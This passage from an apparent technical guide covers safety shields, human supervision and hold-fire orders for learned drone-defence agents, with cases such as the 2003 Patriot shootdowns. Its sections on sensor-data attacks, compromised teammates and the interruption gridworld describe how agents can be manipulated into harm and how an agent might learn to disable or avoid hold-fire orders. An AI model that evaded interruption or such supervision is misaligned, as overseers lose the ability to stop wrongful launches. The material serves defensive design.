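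Too much blocking is harder to notice because nothing crashes. With the 70-metre rule, a friendly drone that circles near the site could stop all launches close to it while intruders fly past. In a simulator, the designer can measure this by letting each blocked launch go ahead in a copy of the episode and checking whether it harms anyone. If 98 of 100 blocked launches would have been harmless, the designer can look for easy improvements, such as more frequent position reports. Reports that are one second old instead of five would shrink the distance from 170 metres to 90.

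The other option is to loosen the rule, but the 98 harmless cases do not by themselves justify that. If each friendly drone is worth 19 intruders, hitting two friendly drones is as bad as letting 38 intruders through, so allowing all 100 launches would be worthwhile only if they stopped more than 38 intruders.

### Whether to train with the shield on

Training with the shield on keeps agents safe while they explore, which is essential outside a simulator. It can also speed up learning, as it did in Pommerman and in the tasks of Carr and colleagues. But an agent trained behind a shield may not learn to be cautious itself. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign reward when the shield replaces an action. One gives the proposed action the reward that its safe replacement earned, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. The other penalises the proposed action, which discourages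 the agent from proposing it again but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suggest that once a Pommerman agent has learned the basics, designers can remove the filter so that it no longer biases the agent's strategy. This is reasonable for rules that help the agent survive, because an agent that dies loses and can learn from it. But the deaths of teammates and bystanders may barely reduce the agent's reward, so this is poor advice for rules that protect them.

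Adding a shield only after training can also work. In a small two-agent task, Yang and Yoshida found that agents trained without a shield did about as well under the permissive shield as agents trained with it, and neither group collided. Agents trained with the strict shield did barely better than random agents, because the shield left them so little freedom that there was little to learn.

Real shields are imperfect, so the agent's own caution still matters. Suppose a shield blocks 90% of wrongful launches. If the policy proposes one wrongful launch every ten episodes, one gets through every 100 episodes on average. If the policy has learned to rely on the shield and proposes one every episode, ten times as many get through, even though the shield is just as effective.

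A sensible approach is to train in a simulator with the shield on for most episodes and count every blocked launch toward the harm budget as if it had hit. The designer can switch the shield off in some simulated tests to measure how much harm the policy would do without it.

### Which causes of harm a shield can block

Spillover is the harm best suited to shielding, because a model can include teammates' positions, a net's reach and the time the net takes to arrive. The Skynet rule against laying bombs near a teammate is a shield against spillover, though nobody has measured how many teammates it saved. The strongest results, from ElSayed-Aly, Yang and Yoshida, and their colleagues, concern collisions between cooperating agents, a related but easier problem.

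Shields can also reduce the harm from time pressure. The slow calculations happen before the contest, and an agent in a hurry cannot skip the check, which takes milliseconds. When teammates lose their shared picture of the situation, local shields and contracts keep them safe from each other without any messages, but only if all of them have compatible shields and the same model. A shield helps with degraded sensing only if its model accounts for old reports and broken receivers; otherwise it misses the same dangers the agent does.

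A shield enforces only the rules that somebody wrote, so it does not fill gaps in them. It does make those rules binding, which would have helped in cases where a rule existed but people did not follow it. Shields do least to prevent harm caused by misidentification. A shield can require a second look or more certainty before a launch, but if all its evidence wrongly points to an intruder, it will let the agent net a friend.

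## Allow for opponents who exploit the agent's restraint

A shield applies the same rule in every encounter, so opponents can learn the rule and exploit it. In the site-defence example, the shield blocks any launch at a target within 70 metres of a friendly drone. An intruder that stays that close to a returning friendly drone is therefore safe from nets, and also puts that drone at risk of a collision. The intruder's operators can discover this without seeing the shield's code, just by noticing which intruders get through, and an opponent that learns by self-play will find the same pattern.

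### How people exploit cautious vehicles

People can already exploit the caution of self-driving cars. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how human drivers can force cautious cars to give way by driving aggressively. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed the path of a real automated vehicle 20 times. A safety passenger could stop the vehicle at any moment and had to do so three times. Each time, the pedestrian was deliberately testing the safety stop and said afterwards that they would have been less aggressive without it.

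A rule meant to protect pedestrians can also protect people who attack the vehicle, leaving its passengers at risk. In January 2026 a man punched the windows of a Waymo robotaxi for six minutes with three people inside, according to SFist's *What happens when the Waymo you're riding in gets attacked* (2026). The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that Waymo told the passengers it would not direct the car away while someone was standing near it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* describes a similar attack that May.

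Soni and Fox propose that vehicles occasionally refuse to yield, so that pushing in front carries a small risk of a collision or an uncomfortably close pass. This can work because the person who pushes in bears the risk. In the site-defence example, however, an occasional launch at an intruder hiding beside a neutral drone would put much of the risk on the neutral drone.

### Strict and lax rules

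Suppose a net launched at an intruder beside a neutral drone always stops the intruder, but also hits the neutral drone half the time. If the agents don't launch it, the intruder reaches the site, and one time in ten it collides with the neutral drone on the way. The table shows the results for 100 intruders.

| Rule | Intruders fly alone | Intruders fly beside neutral drones |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: never launch near a neutral drone | 0 get through, 0 neutral drones lost | 100 get through, 10 neutral drones lost |
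| Lax: launch anyway | 0 get through, 0 neutral drones lost | 0 get through, 50 neutral drones lost |
| Strict, but follow the intruder and launch once it is clear | 0 get through, 0 neutral drones lost | 20 get through, 10 neutral drones lost |

Under the strict rule, all 100 intruders get through if they hide, and none get through if they don't. Opponents will therefore hide, and ten neutral drones that were in no danger before will be lost. Under the lax rule, opponents gain nothing by hiding, and if they fly alone as a result, no neutral drones are lost.

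But some intruders would be near neutral drones anyway, by chance or because their operators want the agents to cause an outrage. If more than 20 in 100 intruders are near neutral drones, the lax rule leads to the loss of more neutral drones than the strict one. If a neutral drone is worth 19 intruders, the strict rule's losses are equivalent to 290 intruders, and the lax rule is worse once about 31 in 100 intruders are near neutral drones.

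Humphreys (2026), in *Human shields*, analyses the same choice in war. Rebels place a share $r$ of their fighters among civilians, and a state decides whether to attack. If $\theta$ is the weight the state gives to civilian harm and $k$ is how effectively an attack hits the hidden fighters, the state attacks only if $r > \theta/k$. The rebels therefore hide as many fighters as they can without provoking an attack:

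$$r^* = \min\left(\frac{\theta}{k},\,1\right)$$

With $k = 0.8$, raising $\theta$ from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the hidden share from half to three quarters. If everyone knows these values, the state never attacks and no civilians die. Civilians die in the model when others are unsure how much the state values civilian lives. Humphreys conjectures that weaker penalties for killing civilians would reduce hiding if everyone were fully informed, but would probably lead to more violence otherwise. The model is still a work in progress.

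Legal scholars disagree about whether to relax the rules protecting human shields. Rubinstein and Roznai proposed in 2011 that people who volunteer as human shields should not count as civilians when commanders weigh the harm of an attack. Dorf on Law's *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (2014) responds to a more extreme proposal, which would let armies kill any number of shields. It argues that many countries would still hold back, so the incentive to use shields would remain. *Human Shields* (2017) likewise argues that relaxing the rules would do little to deter those willing to use shields.

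That argument is weaker for learned agents, which are restrained only by their training and rules. Opponents could be confident that an agent with a lax rule would launch. But the lax rule would also be more dangerous, because the agent would launch without hesitation even if an intruder came close to a neutral drone by accident.

The war in Afghanistan provides some evidence for both views. In 2009 the commander of the international force told troops to use less firepower near civilians. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, found that the force went from causing about 0.04 civilian casualties per combat incident to about 0.02. But they also think the limits protected the Taliban and probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths. The Taliban caused about 0.15 civilian casualties per incident throughout, so the combined rate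 fell from about 0.19 to 0.17, and total civilian casualties would have risen if the limits led to more than about 12% more incidents. Nobody has shown that they did, since the fighting also varied with the seasons.

Soldiers complained that the limits put them in danger, and in 2010 a new commander gave equal weight to protecting troops and civilians. War on the Rocks reports that civilian deaths caused by the force had fallen 69% by 2012, and argues that there was no sustained rise in troop deaths in firefights. Restraint may therefore endanger the people exercising it less than they fear.

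The third row of the table shows an improved version of the strict rule. The agents still never knowingly endanger a neutral drone, but only 20 intruders now get through by hiding, instead of 100. More intruders still get through by hiding than by flying alone, so opponents have a reason to hide and neutral drones remain at risk of collisions.

Hiding changes the situation, but the agents' information about it is still accurate. Opponents can also give the agents false information by imitating a friendly signal or altering sensor data. A teammate may behave unexpectedly, perhaps because an opponent has taken it over. Hiding, false information and unexpected behaviour by teammates need different defences.

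### Opponents who change the situation

An agent can play well against most opponents and still have a weakness that a particular opponent can exploit. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against fixed agents in simulated contests between humanoid robots. Some of these "adversarial policies" won by collapsing on the ground in odd positions, which made the other robot fall over. Researchers later used the same approach to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games.

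Those opponents made agents lose but did not try to make them cause harm. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a contest between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, so its opponent can win by provoking one of these violations.

The researchers first trained a safety filter, a kind of shield, against an opponent that tried to make the robot unsafe. They then trained the robot to win with the filter on, and kept it on afterwards. To measure how exploitable each policy was, they used the net win rate of its strongest opponent, which is wins minus losses as a share of games. That rate was 0.11 against their method and 0.54 to 0.75 against eight alternatives. Their robots avoided violations in 90% of games.

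Four of the alternatives used the same filter, but only after training. Adding it raised the share of games without violations by up to 22 percentage points. These robots were still easy to exploit, because they kept proposing moves that the filter had to correct. This strengthens the case for training with the filter on, at least when opponents can exploit its corrections.

In trials against a human, a robot trained with constrained policy optimisation committed no violations in ten rounds as defender, but never stopped the human from scoring. A robot trained the same way committed a violation in every round as attacker. Wu and colleagues' own robot succeeded in 70% of rounds in each role. The samples are small and the contest had no bystanders, so the trials don't show how the method would affect harm to others. Wu and colleagues also prove that opponents can't exploit a perfect filter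 if they keep to safe moves themselves, but the proof doesn't cover an intruder that is willing to crash.

### False identities and altered sensor data

The site-defence agents never launch at a contact that has answered a friendly query, so an intruder that can imitate the answer is safe. If a tenth of the 60 intruders in the normal case can do this, six get through. The agents could stop them by ignoring friendly answers, but they would then also net the 28.5 friendly drones that answer. A few imitations can therefore do more harm by destroying trust in the signal than by getting intruders through.

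Opponents may also be able to alter the data from the agents' sensors. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested this on four algorithms that train teams to respect safety limits: MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag. In three simulators covering robot movement, robotic manipulation and driving, the attacker made small changes to what some agents observed, aiming to raise the team's safety cost without lowering its reward.

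The table shows results for a manipulation task with six agents, three of which received altered data. The fourth column gives the strongest attack that left the team's reward intact.

| Algorithm | Safety cost, no attack | Safety cost, random changes | Safety cost, deliberate attack | Reward, before and during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 21.4 | 618.7, 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 632.9, 634.9 |
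| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 50.1 | 542.7, 586.4 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526.3, 537.6 |

The team that was safest before the attack had zero safety cost both then and under random sensor noise, so a designer who tested it only with such noise would have concluded that it was secure. For HASAC-Lag and MACPO, random noise did almost as much damage as the deliberate attack, but it also lowered their rewards, which a supervisor might notice. The deliberate attack raised every team's reward at least slightly. In the site-defence example, a supervisor who watched only the number of intruders stopped would see nothing wrong.

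The paper also proves an upper limit on the damage. If the attacker alters the data of $m$ agents by at most $\epsilon$, the rise in expected safety cost from attacking a single step is at most

$$2m^2\epsilon\, L\, c\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $L$ measures how sharply the agents' behaviour can change when their observations change slightly, $c$ limits how much one agent can affect the safety cost, and $p$ is the greatest chance of entering an unsafe state next. The limit grows with the square of the number of affected agents, but only in proportion to the size of the changes. Actual costs can grow more slowly than the limit. With MAPPO-Lagrangian, the measured cost rose from 8.3 with one affected agent to 21.4 with three, while the limit would rise ninefold.

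The researchers suggest that safety rules create a weakness, because agents that coordinate around a shared limit are more predictable. The main results cannot confirm this because they don't include a team trained without safety rules. The tasks also had no opposing team, and the attacker had full access to the agents' policies. A real opponent would probably know less, so the figures are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often opponents could exploit it.

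### Teammates that have been taken over

The three agents with accurate data in effect had three compromised teammates. The healthy agents can sometimes adjust their actions to offset the harm, but the attack accounted for such adjustments.

Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, warned that an opponent might secretly control one member of a team whose agents had never worked together before. They described this as an open problem and noted that an agent may need to respond differently to an adversarial partner than to an unskilled one. The 2026 analysis measures part of this danger, but full control of a teammate would allow false reports and much larger deviations.

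An earlier idea was to recognise friends and foes by how they respond. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly guesses which of two levers will pay out. It pulls each lever about half the time, either at random or in a fixed order. A friendly environment pays more when the agent is predictable, a hostile one pays less, and an indifferent one pays the same. In principle, an agent could use this to test a teammate it suspects, but the test would need many repetitions, which is unacceptable if each one risks a wrongful launch.

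Teammates need an agent to be predictable, particularly if their shields rely on contracts, but predictability also helps opponents. Designers can keep safety rules fixed and vary behavior that teammates don't depend on, such as patrol routes.

Cross-checks protect more directly. The four site-defence agents could vote on a contact's identity, so that one false report could not cause a launch. Suppose that each healthy agent uses the camera described earlier, which is right 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that a compromised agent always votes for the wrong answer.

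| Votes needed to call a contact an intruder | Compromised agents | Friendly drones called intruders | Intruders recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four | None | 5% | 99.6% |
| Two of four | One | 27% | 97% |
| Three of four | None | 0.4% | 95% |
| Three of four | One | 3% | 73% |

Requiring three votes cuts mistakes about friendly drones to roughly a tenth, even when one agent is compromised. But the team then misses 27% of intruders, because the compromised agent can withhold its vote. Requiring all four votes would let that agent prevent every launch. The calculation assumes that all four agents can see the contact in time. If they all use a camera design that makes the same mistake in fog, the extra votes add much less protection.

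### Constraints that hold against the worst opponent

A team can stay within a harm budget on average across opponents but exceed it against one kind of opponent. Suppose the site-defence team hits 0.2 neutral drones per episode against each of nine kinds of opponent and 2 against a tenth. Its average of 0.38 is within a budget of 0.5, but an opponent who learns to play like the tenth kind can make the team exceed the budget every time.

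Worst-case constrained learning requires the team to stay within its budgets against every opponent policy the designer considers. If $\nu$ is the opponents' policy and $\mathcal N$ is the set of policies considered, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal N}J_R(\pi,\nu)$$

subject to

$$\max_{\nu\in\mathcal N}J_T(\pi,\nu)\le d_T \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\nu\in\mathcal N}J_B(\pi,\nu)\le d_B$$

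Each line is evaluated against its own worst opponent. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, explain why this causes trouble for the usual Lagrangian method. Suppose one kind of opponent rushes the site, and ten more intruders get through but the agents make no wrongful hits. Another kind hides among neutral drones, and two more intruders get through and the agents hit one neutral drone. If the team loses 1 point per intruder and 6 per wrongful hit, rushing lowers its combined score by 10 and hiding lowers it by 8. A single opponent trained to lower the combined score will therefore rush. The team then stays under its budget for wrongful hits, so the algorithm lowers the penalty, which makes the hiding opponent even less likely to appear in training.

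Ganguly and colleagues instead use a large fixed penalty that applies only to harm above the budget. With a budget of 0.5 hits and a penalty of 30, hiding lowers the team's score by 2 + 30 × 0.5 = 17 points, so the training opponent now hides and exposes the violation.

Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, builds a model of the environment and tracks where the model is uncertain. In each episode it chooses the agent's policy using optimistic estimates and the adversary's using pessimistic ones, plays them against each other, and updates the model. They prove limits on total regret and total violation. Regret is how far the agent's worst-case reward falls short of the best achievable, added up over all episodes. Violation adds up how far the agent breaks the constraint, and safe episodes cannot cancel out unsafe ones. Under certain conditions on how easy the environment is to learn, both totals grow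 more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. If violation grew with the square root of the number of episodes, going from 100 episodes to 10,000 would cut the average by a factor of ten.

The proof assumes that small changes in states and actions have limited effects, that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, and that the agent sees the full state. The site-defence agents don't see the full state, and a tiny change in a net's path can turn a miss into a hit. The limits also grow exponentially with the length of an episode. A factor of 1.5 per step multiplies them by about 58 over ten steps and by about $4\times10^{17}$ over a hundred. The violation total counts only the adversaries that the algorithm chose, so it doesn't limit the harm that another opponent could cause.

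The two experiments were small, and neither included teammates or bystanders. In one, an agent balanced a pole on a cart while an adversary disturbed its motion. RHC-UCRL kept the cost below its limit of 30 and earned slightly more reward than an earlier algorithm with no constraint. The earlier algorithm exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. In the other experiment, the agent had to keep a pendulum upright. RHC-UCRL again stayed within its limit, but earned less reward than the earlier algorithm.

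*TCRL* (2026) applies the worst-case idea to altered observations. It trains a network to estimate the greatest safety cost an attacker could cause with changes of a limited size, and requires that estimate to stay below the threshold. This fits the sensor attacks better, but the designer still has to guess how large the changes might be.

### What the defences cost in caution

Training against a hostile opponent helps only if the opponent has the right aim. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. If the site-defence agents earn points only for stopping intruders, such an adversary gains nothing by provoking wrongful hits. Designers should therefore reward some training opponents for every wrongful hit the agents make. These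 opponents should earn nothing for ramming neutral drones themselves, or they may do that instead of looking for the agents' weaknesses.

Agents trained this way can become too cautious. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains driving software against hostile road users, warns that enforcing constraints under attack can make a policy overly conservative and worse at normal driving. Its formulation therefore also requires the policy to stay close to its normal behaviour. Site-defence agents that constantly met intruders beside neutral drones in training might learn to ignore every contact near a neutral drone, even in ordinary traffic. Mixing ordinary and hostile opponents reduces this risk. The designer can measure the excess caution by counting how many more ordinary intruders get through than before this training.

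Widening the shield's distance from 70 to 100 metres allows for errors in position reports, but it also doubles the area around each friendly drone in which an intruder is safe. More frequent position reports would protect the drone without enlarging that area. A margin in the harm budget gives intruders no such safe area, but it does reduce the number of launches. It also protects poorly against altered data, since even the MAPPO-Lagrangian team, which had no safety cost before the attack, reached 21.4 during it.

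## Plan for communication, hold-fire orders and human supervision

Agents can be badly informed because someone on their own side failed to pass on information, even when no opponent has deceived them. That happened in both the Gettysburg and Black Hawk shootdowns. Better training for a single agent can't fix this problem. The team also needs rules for what its members tell each other, what each does when radio contact is lost, and who can stop a launch.

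### What teammates have to share

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many US ground units carried trackers that reported their positions. Hart (2004), in *Fratricide*, describes two main kinds. One worked only within line of sight, and fast-moving Marine units outran its range. The other used satellites, but some updates arrived as much as five minutes late. Neither could exchange data with the other or with US aircraft. Hart thinks compatible systems could have helped prevent several air attacks on friendly ground troops.

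In the site-defence example, a friendly drone could fly six kilometres in five minutes. The shield would then have to block launches within about six kilometres of the drone's last reported position, instead of within 70 metres. The agents would have to either give up most of their defence or leave the drone unprotected.

Agents need to share changes of plan as well as their positions. *Errors in the Heat of Battle*, by Wilson, Salas and colleagues, recounts how a company of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan split into two groups in April 2004. One group changed its route but could not report the change from in and around a canyon. Friendly fire then killed Pat Tillman and an Afghan soldier. The Gettysburg also missed a change of plan when it did not receive news of which jets were still flying.

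The table shows what the site-defence agents might share. The time limits are set so that a report has at most a 5% chance of being out of date. This calculation uses a 2% chance per minute that friendly drones take off unannounced, and identification equipment that fails at random eleven times a day, as often as the Gettysburg's did.

| Information | When to send it | How long to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
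| Position and course | Every second | The protected distance grows by 20 metres for each second of age |
| Number of friendly drones in the air | At each take-off and landing, and every two minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Health of the identification equipment | At each fault and after each test | 7 minutes |
| Intention to launch a net | Before the launch | Until the net has landed |
| Change of task or route | Before the change begins | Until the next change, if every teammate has confirmed it |

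Without the confirmation in the last row, a sender cannot know whether a message arrived. Wilson, Salas and colleagues count this "closed-loop" communication among the skills of a good team.

### When the link fails

An agent can't tell a quiet teammate from a broken link unless teammates send regular signals. Suppose each sends one every second and 10% are lost at random. An agent that declares the link lost after three missing signals in a row will raise a false alarm about three times an hour. If it waits for five, false alarms come less than once a day, but when the link does fail, the agent acts on outdated information for two more seconds.

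The designer has to choose whether an agent that loses its link holds fire until the link returns or keeps following its last order. The two options differ only if that order allowed launches.

Suppose it allowed the agents to net silent contacts that the camera labels "intruder". In the normal case, that rule stops 54 intruders per 100 contacts and hits 1.15 other drones, a net gain of about 32 if each wrongful hit counts as 19 intruders. If the busy hour begins during the outage and many replies fail, it stops 9 and hits 4.2, a net loss of about 71. If $G$ is the gain when nothing has changed, $L$ is the loss when it has, and $q$ is the probability of a change, following the last order is better than restraint only while

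$$q < \frac{G}{G+L} = \frac{32}{32+71} \approx 0.31$$

If the change has a 2% chance of happening each minute, $q$ passes this limit after about 18 minutes. Permission to launch should therefore expire at a time the designer calculates in advance.

Restraint during an outage does harm if intruders arrive, and an opponent who can jam the radio can cause an outage. An expiry time helps less if opponents know it, because they can jam the link and wait. A second link of a different kind, such as a cable or a light signal, makes jamming the radio less useful to them.

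For uncrewed systems whose operators select the targets, the Pentagon's 2012 rules on autonomous weapons allowed a system that lost its communications link to attack targets already selected, but not to choose new ones. This limits new misidentifications but doesn't protect a teammate or bystander who comes near a selected target after the link fails.

An agent's prohibitions should remain in force after its permissions expire. If it has committed to staying out of a corridor, its teammates' shields may still rely on that commitment. Each agent also needs a route that its teammates know it will follow when it loses contact, because a drone that hovers on the route home instead can cause a collision.

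Restarting after an interruption is also dangerous. In December 2001, a US team in Afghanistan called in a bomber strike on its own position, which Hart attributes to a battery failure and poor training on the equipment. The Washington Post reported in 2002 that the satellite positioning receiver had displayed its own location after a battery change, and that the soldier using it mistook this for the target's location. A safer device would have left the target blank until someone re-entered it.

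### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two shootdowns by the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system involved both the loss of a shared picture and too much trust in automation. A Patriot normally needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft are much easier to mistake for missiles.

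Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, had advised against using the automatic mode for ordinary air defence, and the Army's first guidance ruled it out. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step. The mode appeared to work, so the Army came to trust it. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

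In 2003 the Patriots' main task was again to stop ballistic missiles, though they could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged them a substantial success against ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and hit at least eight.

In the first shootdown, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and its crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". They apparently wanted someone to check again before each launch.

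Some time later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and hit it, killing the pilot.

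That is Hawley's 2017 account, but in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Better identification might have saved the jet if it was misclassified, but if the target was a false track, nobody had aimed at the jet, and even a perfect identification reply from it might not have stopped the launch. The Defense Science Board notes that the data were often too limited to determine the exact causes.

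The Board did identify three broad failings. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriots, ships and AWACS aircraft did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". And the Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software. That training suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with nine missile engagements and 41,000 friendly flights.

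An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that air-defence controllers needed a better way to talk directly to aircraft. It also said that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

Crews could easily come to trust the software, and that trust was dangerous. There were two wrongful engagements in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, so a crew could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing a mistake. But real missiles were so rare that these two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units.

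Hawley's 2007 report says that operational tests of the Patriot software had revealed classification errors, which developers did not fully fix and trainers did not teach soldiers about. The Patriot community's culture nevertheless stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." When something unusual happened, soldiers had very little time to work out what it was.

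### Hold-fire orders

The standby rule was a makeshift hold-fire order, and it failed because lifting the hold amounted to an order to fire. A designer should specify the hold-fire order in advance, as carefully as any other function. Lifting the hold should never start a launch. Agents should instead drop whatever they had queued and identify each contact again.

People under friendly fire are often the first to know that something is wrong. Tillman shouted for a ceasefire, but the gunfire drowned him out. In the Gettysburg case, no order to stop shooting came for almost five minutes after a radio plea. Any teammate should therefore be able to issue a hold-fire order through a channel that works during a fight, but only a named supervisor should be able to lift it early.

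A compromised teammate or a forged message could wrongly stop the agents from firing. Agents should accept only authenticated orders, and a hold from an ordinary teammate could lapse after 30 seconds unless the supervisor extends it. The agents have 90 seconds to launch against an intruder 2,000 metres away, so one false hold would usually still leave them enough time. If the same teammate keeps sending false holds, the supervisor can block its orders.

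The order also has to take effect before the next launch. Suppose all four agents launch at friendly drones by mistake, and each can launch again every five seconds. They will launch eight more nets if a hold takes 12 seconds to reach them, and none if it takes two. This delay includes the time a person needs to notice the mistake and find the right button, which may be longer than the radio delay.

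Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not done so. Hawley considers this unfair because he doubts that the crew knew what they had fired at. Aborting helps only if someone discovers the mistake in time. The agents can't recall a net after launch, so each could announce a launch two seconds ahead and check for a hold-fire order at the moment of release. An intruder would get 40 metres closer during those two seconds.

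A learned agent may also have a reason to avoid hold-fire orders. Leike and colleagues built a grid environment in which a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent on its way to a goal. A button disables the interruption, and the visible reward favours pressing it. Site-defence agents that earn points only for stopping intruders could similarly learn to stay out of radio range. The hold should therefore operate through the shield, where the policy cannot override it, and losing contact should not let an agent launch more freely.

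Rehearsals should include a weak radio link, a hold order in the middle of a launch, and a false hold order. They should measure how long the order takes to work and how many nets the agents launch after it is given. The people who would give the order need the practice as much as the agents do. In extracts that Hawley quotes, the Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed them on.

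### Whether human approval prevents harm

The argument for having a person approve each launch is that software handles unusual situations poorly. Hawley calls the Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle ambiguous cases, whereas a person may have information that the system lacks. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control.

The war provides little evidence that requiring launch approval works. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took over the authority to approve every Patriot launch, and there were no more shootdowns. But no more ballistic missiles came either, so the crews had nothing to shoot at. Hawley adds that crews often have too little time to ask for approval when a missile comes.

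Approval can also become a formality. Hawley reports that the military had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and that in practice a "warm body" at the controls could satisfy the requirement. People are poor at watching for rare failures over long periods, and they slowly lose the skills they need to step in. The Army changed its training and added checks after 2003, but similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that a system's design largely determines whether people can supervise it, so reviewers should examine the design for this before the military buys the system.

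To contribute, a supervisor needs information beyond a target's label. Suppose the site-defence agents propose 100 launches, five of them at friendly or neutral drones, and sparing one such drone is worth letting 19 intruders through. A supervisor with access to flight plans might veto three of those five launches and 9.5 of the 95 correct ones. Sparing three drones is worth 57 intruders, so the vetoes gain the equivalent of 47.5 intruders. A supervisor who sees only the label "intruder" can do no better than veto at random. Vetoing a tenth of all launches at random would spare half a drone on average, worth 9.5 intruders, but would also let 9.5 intruders through, for no net gain.

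Time also limits how much one person can supervise. If a proper check takes ten seconds, one person can check six launch proposals a minute, so if 20 arrive in a minute, 14 go unchecked. Those 14 launches go ahead automatically if silence counts as consent, while up to 14 intruders get through if it counts as refusal. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the system too little can also cause it to fail.

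Human approval is worth most when launches are few and the supervisor has independent information. Experiments on identification aids suggest that it also helps to tell people how reliable the system is. A designer can test whether approval has become a formality by running drills that include proposed launches the supervisor should reject. If the supervisor approves 18 out of 20 of these, the designer should treat the system as automatic in the safety case.

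When launches come too fast to check each one, people can still supervise the conditions for launching. They can count the friendly drones in the air, close part of the airspace to nets, or switch off automatic launching when the identification equipment fails.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase, like "positive human control", leaves much to interpretation.

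The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or get an operator's input. According to the Pentagon's ManTech site, senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before use. One of the exemptions covers supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so a system much like the Patriot in automatic mode might not need that review.

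These rules may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still discussing what the update should contain in late July. It is unclear whether the department has issued it, so readers relying on the 2023 text may need to check for a newer version.

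In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) warns that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm if it weakens safeguards. The letter adds that adversaries might manipulate hastily introduced systems into causing such incidents to get host countries to restrict American forces.

International rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, met in Geneva. They agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether those rules would be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States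 and Russia. Until international rules exist, designers have to work from national rules and the existing law of war.

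## Test the agents before and during use

Rules that require realistic testing leave developers to decide what to test. The six causes of harm are a good starting list, because a tester can reproduce each of them in a simulator and count the teammates and bystanders who are hit.

### Turn each cause into a fault

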